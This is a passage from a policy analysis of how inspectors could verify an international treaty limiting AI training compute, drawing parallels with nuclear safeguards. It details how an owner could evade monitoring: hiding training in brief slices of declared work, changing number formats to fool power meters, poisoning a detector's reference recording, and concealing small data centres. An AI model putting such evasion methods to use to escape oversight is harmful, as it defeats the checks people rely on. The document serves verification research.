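The universities paid about 30,000 dollars per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 450 chips, bringing the total to about 500, or around a thousandth of the 450,000 estimate. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap gives some idea of how little of the trade is visible in public records. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it searched only about six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly named in the documents.

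The Megaspeed finding could matter far more than the other two, because the company's imports would amount to roughly 120,000 chips at 300,000 dollars per eight-chip server. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. That is a reason to inspect its data centres, but it does not show that the chips have left them. If the chips are running, a register with delay checks could help establish within days whether they are still there.

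### Untrackable or untracked?

The smuggling record is poor evidence that chips cannot be tracked, because nobody had to track most exported chips after the first sale. In June 2025, CNAS (2025) was still urging the Commerce Department to make companies report re-exports and changes of ownership. Around then, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the department had no reliable way to know where chips went after export. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and acknowledged the smuggling before the Senate only in December 2026. A nuclear regime with no transfer reports, no seals and few inspections would presumably lose material too.

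The Super Micro case is the best counterevidence because officials did visit, but testing the chips' keys would have exposed the alleged replicas.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. Nvidia's coverage of more than 100,000 chips makes this hard to accept for chips in data centres. The article's stronger objection is that a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and only monitoring the work itself could distinguish the two uses.

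Tracking may also produce more leads than the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can follow. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS's small budget and outdated technology already hamper enforcement, and that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully solve this. CSET's researchers expect enforcement to find and break up large smuggling rings, but not to stop all smuggling. They also think nobody can know how many smugglers the extra cost of evading location checks would deter.

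That standard would be too loose for a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since about a thousand missing chips would be enough for a banned run. The treaty would also have to work against governments, which have more money than smugglers, control the networks on their own territory and can take chips apart in a laboratory. Required tracking of exports would probably make large diversions much harder to hide, but neither the smuggling record nor the experience with Nvidia's software shows how well the method would work against a state.

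## Can inspectors account for a declared cluster and the work it does?

A chip can stay at its registered address all year and still spend part of that time on a banned training run. So inspectors at a declared cluster need to know what the owner used the chips for, as well as whether the chips are there and connected as stated. They can confirm that the chips are there mostly by counting and visual inspection. Work leaves no object to count, so inspectors have to measure it, and the measurements have errors.

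### Checking the building and the wiring

Inspectors would count the chips by sampling serial numbers and testing identities, as at any other site. They would also check the building. The IAEA compares a nuclear plant with its declared design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same at data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster.

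A building's power supply can also hint at undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, so a hidden room with 1,000 would need roughly 1 megawatt. If a building with 10,000 declared chips had power and cooling for 11 megawatts, inspectors could ask why, though the owner might just have left room to grow.

The wiring matters because five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would restrict the connections between chips. Chips with slow connections can still run finished models for users, but they are much less efficient at training large ones. Inspectors can trace the cables during a visit, but the owner could rewire the cluster afterwards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) leaves open how anyone could later verify the way the chips had been connected. Seals on network cabinets might help if technicians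 seldom need to change the cabling.

A cluster could pass all these checks and still be used to break an agreement. Shavit points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and only the code and data differ.

### A balance of chip-hours

Computing time behaves like the solutions in a reprocessing plant. It comes in a large, uniform quantity, and an owner can divert a little of it at any moment. A convenient unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. For any period,

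number of chips × hours = declared work + idle time + remainder

The remainder corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF). A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for them only to within 5 per cent, they cannot say how 360,000 chip-hours were used. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP every month, or half the strictest proposed training limit. It is also enough for five runs at the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP that the same draft treaty sets for further training of existing models.

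The owner could hide work that takes up 5 per cent of the month without leaving a conspicuous gap, by using the whole cluster for three minutes of every hour rather than for 36 hours at once.

| Chips | FLOP a month if 1% is uncertain | If 5% is uncertain | If 20% is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 20.2 million, the estimated world total of frontier AI chips, if all were H100s | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 |

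Detection is harder if 5 per cent is the standard error and not the largest possible error. As in a nuclear plant, inspectors could then reliably detect a loss only if it were at least 3.3 times the standard error. In the cluster of 10,000 chips, that would be 1.2 million chip-hours, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. To detect a diversion of 10^24 FLOP within a month, inspectors would need a standard error just under 3 per cent. If the owner spread the diversion over a year, they would need a standard error of about 0.25 per cent.

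Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits in which a company works out each customer's computation by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, utilisation and active time. The company then compares the total with the hours it billed. The bills are useful because the customer has a copy, but a company that uses its own chips may not bill anyone. Customers could also split their work between several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share information.

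Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves, is a particularly weak point. Suppose an owner declares a run that occupies all 10,000 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed, but better software raises the figure to 44 per cent. The job then takes 9 per cent less time, which frees about 650,000 chip-hours a month. That is enough for a banned run, and the owner would still have the declared model to show inspectors.

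Inspectors also can't correct a bad balance by measuring again, because the chip-hours are gone once the month ends. They have only the records and whatever they measured at the time. At a reprocessing plant, by contrast, operators can stop work and clean out the tanks to find missing plutonium.

### Saving snapshots of the model

Shavit's scheme would let inspectors avoid estimating the total. They would instead check what chips were doing at randomly chosen moments.

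1. At random times, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy, and stores the hash where the owner cannot change it.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights.
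4. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes, and ask for the transcript that explains each one.
5. They re-run a few short segments of the training and check that the results roughly match the saved weights. An exact match is unlikely because small hardware differences build up.

Inspectors can count and sample snapshots as they do fuel assemblies. If 5 per cent of a cluster's chip-hours went to hidden training, inspectors who checked 59 random snapshots would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one from that training. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so 10,000 chips would produce about 30,000 a month. If 1 per cent of the chip-hours were hidden, inspectors would need to check 299 of those snapshots for the same 95 per cent chance.

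Inspectors would still have to physically examine chips, because an owner with unlimited physical access could probably defeat the firmware. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. Under Shavit's formula, an owner of 100,000 H100s would have to present about 7,600 chips a year for inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation of a 10^24 FLOP training limit. That probability applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation.

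The scheme depends on inspectors recognising a false transcript, and nobody has a proven method for that. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the re-running test, and a government might be willing to use more computation on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests making owners commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the firmware will save. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data as it goes. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023.

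The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, since different programs store them in different places. Some owners also use AI chips for other purposes, such as running climate models. Shavit sees no straightforward way to distinguish such work from training, and would exempt some chips until there is one. An owner could then secretly train models on the exempt chips.

### Six ways to check what chips did

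Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so an owner would have to defeat all of them. Shavit's scheme combines parts of two, using chip features to record activity and separate hardware to re-run it.

| Approach | Evidence it would give inspectors | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | Basic features on sale, complete records still a research problem |
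| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | Designs and cost estimates, with new hardware needed for full coverage |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with re-run work | Tests on single chips and in simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Established in other fields |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Established in other fields |
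| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacking | In use, but difficult for other countries to check |

#### Features built into chips

Secure boot is meant to stop a chip from starting with unapproved control software. Confidential computing is meant to let a chip run an agreed program on data that neither the owner nor the inspector reveals to the other. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

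That falls short of a complete and trustworthy record of everything a chip did. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (late 2026) that the tamper-resistant monitoring firmware such schemes need did not yet exist.

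#### Devices on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A tap on the network could copy a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors could compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to cover all the traffic. The owner would store the data and inspectors would store hashes of it, so inspectors could later ask for any part and use the hashes to check that it was genuine.

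The storage looks affordable. For 100,000 chips, it would cost 22.5 million euros on a deliberately pessimistic estimate, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The analysis is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only the declared work is still an unsolved problem. The fastest connections are also proprietary and sometimes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them before anyone could tap them all.

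#### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter on the power cable is attractive to inspectors because the owner cannot reprogram it, but the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues found that, on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of about 13.5, and changing the values being processed altered it by a factor of almost 2. An owner can therefore declare work that appears to need a lot of energy, do it in a way that uses less, and use the difference for other work. In a demonstration, the chip did hidden arithmetic equal to 41 per cent of its maximum capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

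They also calculated the maximum amount of hidden work a meter could miss, depending on what else inspectors know. In each row of the table, inspectors also know everything listed in the rows above it.

| What inspectors know besides the power use | Hidden work they cannot rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
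| That hidden work uses as much energy per operation as parts of a real language model | 7.1% |
| That the chip was never cold and idle during the period | 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100 per cent because hidden work can use a number format that runs twice as fast as the declared one. Inspectors would have to know the chip's clock speed to get the figure down to 34 per cent, and there is no usable method for finding it yet. Without the clock speed, the figure stays at around 100 per cent.

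These are shares of the chip's theoretical maximum, while real training achieves perhaps 40 per cent of it. If H100s behaved like the A100, the best case of 5.9 per cent would still be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month in the cluster of 10,000 chips. The table assumes that every factor favours the owner at once, which may be impossible. Even so, inspectors cannot currently guarantee a remainder as small as 5 per cent with power meters alone.

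#### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current in an H200's power cable and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98 per cent with nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. Disguising the training of a small add-on to a model by mixing it with other work cut detection to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98 per cent with a further test.

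An owner can always invent a disguise that a detector's designers did not expect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore uses a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson hid training in declared work on one H200, in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector found all 188 scored episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An owner who trained for three minutes in every hour would have to evade this sort of detection.

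The detector is vulnerable because it learns from a recording of declared work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed one form of hidden training completely. It showed no sign of failing and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would have falsely reassured inspectors. They would have to control the recording themselves and test the detector with well-disguised training.

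An alarm means only that the chip did something its owner had not declared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation. The experiment used a tiny model on a single chip, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a cluster running many models for many customers.

A meter for the whole building would need less access. In large training runs, all the chips typically compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Varying the amount of work in each step hid the training in up to 73 per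 cent of five-minute periods, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way over a day.

In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If that held for large models, a remainder of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would give the owner only as much training as 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP without the disguise. These results come from simulated power data, and other machines with a similar rhythm of power use could set off the detector.

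Such detectors help most when the owner has declared no training. If the owner has permission to train one model, detecting training doesn't reveal whether the chips are also training another.

#### Asking the people involved

The three approaches that rely on people could start soonest. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that they can safely report a lie.

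People can expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the chips or falsify the recordings, and that person might talk. It is hard to put a detection probability on this. A government could choose a few loyal people and watch them closely, and automation will probably reduce the number it needs.

#### Large projects and small remainders

Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s reach about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times the strictest proposed limit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sensors and taps outside the chip are imprecise, so they suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared use. They expect owners to be able to evade the technical approaches until research advances considerably. The 2026 experiments are part of that research, but none tested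 a whole cluster against an owner who adapted to the detector.

### Bringing the chips together

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that could take effect before these methods mature. Governments would move chips into monitored facilities, and no group larger than 16 H100s could remain outside. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and would begin by determining whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. As tamper-resistant features became available, the treaty would allow more uses with fewer inspections. None of the other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would consolidate chips in this way.

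Inspectors who stayed on site, as the IAEA wanted them to at reprocessing plants, could supervise the recordings used to train detectors, watch for rewiring, test chips without notice and respond to an alarm within minutes.

Consolidation also makes it practical to switch chips off. If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the draft treaty would have the owner power them down and inspectors check that they stay off. This removes those chip-hours from the balance, and checking that a chip draws no power is far easier than checking what it computes. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the system technically sufficient because a complete shutdown is available as a last resort, but they do not consider whether governments would agree to it. A shutdown would be very expensive for the owner, so inspectors would presumably face strong pressure to accept a doubtful explanation instead.

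Moving chips does not make the measurements more accurate. If inspectors could account for the world's 20.2 million frontier chips only to within 5 per cent, the computation left unaccounted for each month would be about 10^27 FLOP wherever the chips were. Owners would have to pay for the move, and a government might worry about putting its most valuable computers in a few known places. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk.

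### What else the inspectors would learn

Governments may refuse access even if they intend to comply. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI an argument that political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made about why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough to trust its rival, but the same access can reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. In 1963, for example, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, partly because inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

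Daley thinks better technology could make this problem worse for AI, because tools that extract more evidence of compliance from the data also extract more secrets. Research on sensors supports this. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic signals or memory traffic. A slow meter for a whole building probably reveals much less, but so far it has detected hidden training only in simulations.

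Both Shavit and Baker et al. propose using a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no outside connection, to keep the information confidential. The inspecting side would supply and operate the chips. The owner would guard the room, block radio signals and search people as they left. The owner would bring in the model and data, and hashes would show that they matched the earlier declaration. Inspectors could then re-run parts of the training and take out only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Owners who did not want inspectors in their data centres could remove the storage drives and send chips to a neutral site.

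This could protect weights and training data fairly well, but it creates a conflict over whether the tests should be secret. Shavit wants inspectors to keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, because an owner who knows every test can prepare a forgery that passes. But the owner then can't be sure what information the secret tests extract. Baker and colleagues suggest either letting out so little information that even a hostile test could not leak much, or having the trusted cluster limit what a test can read. Both sides would still have to trust the equipment. If the inspecting side used the same type of chip as the owner, a hidden flaw in it could falsify the result, and converting the owner's software for a different chip would take extra work.

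A country also cannot use a trusted cluster to hide how many chips it has or how heavily it uses them, because inspectors need those figures for the balance. Daley considers some of this disclosure the purpose of an agreement, since it would give each side early warning of what the other was building. Both governments would have to want that exchange, and a country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival, however well the inspectors protected its secrets.

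## Can inspectors find chips and data centres that nobody declared?

Inspectors could count every chip a country declares, confirm each chip's identity and measure its work, and still miss an undeclared data centre. The IAEA had this problem in Iraq, where its inspections of declared sites missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

### The buildings next door

By 1990 Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors checked the reactor fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, and found it in place. Iraq was also secretly developing calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes, and some of this work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had access only to agreed points in the declared buildings. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had never done so at an undeclared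 site.

Iraq built its main calutron plant at Tarmiya without a security fence and supplied it through buried power cables, so its purpose was hard to tell from aerial photographs. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector described the calutrons, and in June inspectors photographed trucks removing parts of them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors could still account for all the declared fuel, so item accountancy had worked as designed.

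In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2, which was meant to produce proposals within two years. Some proposals needed no new legal authority, such as wiping surfaces at declared sites and analysing the dust for traces of undeclared work. The rest went into the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it has to describe every building on a nuclear site, along with related research and manufacturing that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to declare the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them, and inspectors could have visited them to check.

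The agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts check the state's declarations against inspection results, satellite images, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments. If they find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material, the agency concludes that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It still has not reached this conclusion for dozens of states where the Additional Protocol is in force.

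Even a justified suspicion may not get inspectors into a site. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, after its analysis of plutonium samples contradicted the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An AI inspectorate could copy most of this system, but not the dust analysis. In 2003 Iran delayed an inspection of a workshop in Tehran while it renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. Computation leaves no such residue, so the owner of a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips in 125 servers could remove it within 24 hours using a couple of lorries. Inspectors would then find an empty room with an unusually large power connection, which would be suspicious but prove little.

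### Chips sold before there was a register

A register of new chips would not include the millions that companies have already sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the worldwide stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which is a measure of computing capacity. It converts each chip by comparing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Inspectors would need a separate count of the physical chips.

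According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to companies based in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

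"Traced" is too strong a word here, because nobody has matched serial numbers to buildings. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosures about its biggest customers, analysts' estimates and the large companies' own spending to infer how many chips each of those companies bought. These estimates also don't show which country the chips are in.

Even careful estimates of this kind can be wrong by far more than a treaty could tolerate. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the error at around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total. Under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP with monthly checks, an error of that size equals more than 1,000 significant quantities (SQs). Two weeks later, Epoch AI added an estimate of the chips smuggled into China, which the ownership figures had left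 out.

Many chips are also on their way to a buyer or in storage until a data centre is ready. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. An opening inventory would therefore need a fixed date, and everyone holding chips on that date, including shippers, server builders and warehouses, would have to declare them.

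Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving roughly a million. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP, the loosest of the proposed training limits, in 29 days. The bound also depends on known owners being honest. A government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from a company whose purchases are public knowledge, and those chips would still be counted among the 15.7 million.

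#### Reconstructing past production

Nuclear inspectors have had to check a programme's history. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then had to decide whether the country had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had made. Inspectors went through the enrichment plant's daily operating records and compared the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. Their first comparison suggested that some uranium-235 was missing. After more work on the records and the waste, they concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. Although South Africa cooperated throughout, the agency did not conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

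Sometimes even the owner can't account for all its stock. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of the government's plutonium. The department could not account for 2.8 tonnes (350 SQs), or 2.5 per cent of the 111.4 tonnes the government had made or acquired since the 1940s. A similar error for AI chips would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium, because they have serial numbers. If Nvidia, AMD, Google and the other chip designers gave inspectors the serial number of every AI chip they had sold, and every owner declared the serial numbers of the chips they held, inspectors could compare the two lists to identify the missing chips. They would know how many chips to look for and who first bought each one, but not where the chips were. If a government left a warehouse of foreign chips off its declaration, those chips would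 still be on the list of missing chips.

Many chips on such a list would still be missing for innocent reasons. If owners threw away 0.45 per cent of their chips a year, the replacement rate at one American supercomputing centre, a stock of 20 million would lose about 90,000 a year, often without a record of the serial number. A state could claim that its secret chips were among those thrown away. The list would also include smuggled chips, more than 450,000 by one estimate. For Huawei's chips, inspectors would depend on Chinese records, though they could compare those records with the dies and memory that came from abroad.

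The longer a chip register is delayed, the more unregistered chips inspectors would have to find. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, a register that covered only new chips would include 70 per cent of all capacity after one year and 91 per cent after two, though the older, unregistered chips would still work.

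### How many data centres outsiders have found

Researchers without special access have located a growing share of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the chips in identified facilities at 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. They take the 15 per cent from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025.

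That figure is out of date. *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis, put the share at 26 per cent at the end of March, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million. By 16 September, the database covered 44 per cent, spread across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

But the world's stock grew too. At 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached about 35 million H100-equivalents by mid-September. Capacity at sites missing from the database would then have risen from 15 million to almost 20 million, even though its share of the total had fallen. Most of that capacity is presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has added yet.

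Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, existing databases, social media and satellite images, then estimates their capacity from images and permits. This has also worked in China, where Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But companies usually want investors and customers to know about their data centres, while a government breaking a treaty would keep its data centres secret.

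The database is also skewed towards big sites. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 200 megawatts (MW) each. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure for any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power. A 100 MW site can hold very roughly 100,000 H100s.

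### Where detection breaks down

Finding a site without the owner's help depends on what it looks like from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find the size at which each detection method stops working, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide anything.

The main sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 MW and must remove the same amount of heat, usually with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is unusual.

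A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, or around 180,000, have central chillers. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units of a type found on 43 per cent of commercial buildings.

#### Four small data centres

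The 10 MW limit also has some experimental support. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed every one below.

Only four of the data centres were below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows that small sites are harder to recognise, but not that satellites can't find them, and it provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

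The reported results don't include how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters just as much in a search. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false leads, roughly twice the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out in a year.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can tell AI data centres from other data centres in satellite photographs, and think inspectors may sometimes confuse data centres with other industrial buildings. Infrared images could help, because a data centre that runs day and night may stay within a narrow range of temperatures. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side, but these pictures show only the outside of the building, and the aircraft need permission to fly over it.

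#### Power records

A data centre's electricity use hardly changes between day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors with access to a utility's records could search for customers with a steady load.

At 10 MW, there are few enough sites for inspectors to check. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above that size at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock, as do cryptocurrency miners, which had 137 known sites in the United States alone. At 1 MW, the sites to check include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and the number of data centres rises to between 1,325 and 30,000. At 100 kW, they include mid-size businesses, which number in the millions.

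Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images, on the grounds that the two are independent. If each method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of America's commercial buildings, each would produce 59,000 false suspects, but only 590 buildings would be flagged by both if their errors were independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the same buildings would often fail both tests. A large hospital, for example, has chillers on its roof and uses power all night.

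An owner can also avoid the utility by generating electricity on site. This is easy at a small scale, but fuel deliveries can reveal the site. A 10 MW diesel plant burns around 60,000 litres a day, or about two road tankers. A 1 MW plant would need only one tanker every five days, which nobody would notice.

#### The gap between the limits and what can be found

The table puts these sizes beside the time each cluster would need to reach the strictest and the loosest proposed training limits.

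| H100s | Power | Visible cooling | Could outsiders find it if nobody hid it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many large towers or chillers | Yes | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Mostly | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Doubtful | 29 days | 79 years |
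| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No | 9.5 months | 790 years |

A site's power supply gives only a rough estimate of how many chips it can run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses a figure of about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, including servers and network equipment, so 10 MW might support fewer than 7,000. Newer chips do more computing for the same amount of power, so a 10 MW site could have more computing capacity than that H100 count suggests.

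Scher and colleagues would allow no unmonitored group larger than 16 H100s. People who favour this limit recognise that such small groups are hard to find. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a closely related draft treaty, describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of 10,000, 625 times the limit, as probably fairly easy. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100.

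A limit of 10^27 FLOP is much better suited to what inspectors could detect. If they could find every cluster of 10,000 H100s or more, a smaller one would need over eight years to reach the limit. But if the computing power needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP now would take 10^24 in less than four years, and a cluster too small for inspectors to find could develop it in far less time.

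This also weakens one of Koopmanschap and Barten's more hopeful arguments, that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A group of 500 chips that was harmless then could become dangerous a few years later, so inspectors would have to keep looking for smaller and smaller groups.

### When somebody is hiding it

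These estimates assume that the owner hasn't tried to hide the site. If the owner actively conceals it, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 would be enough to break any of the four proposed limits within a year, including the loosest.

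Syria has shown that a building's cooling can be concealed. In the early 2000s it built a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates, apparently copying a North Korean design with a heat output of about 25 MW, similar to that of a data centre with 25,000 H100s. The reactor had no cooling tower, and its pipes to the river ran underground. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images in 2005 but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 photographs from a human source, taken inside the building, showed that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed it before it started up.

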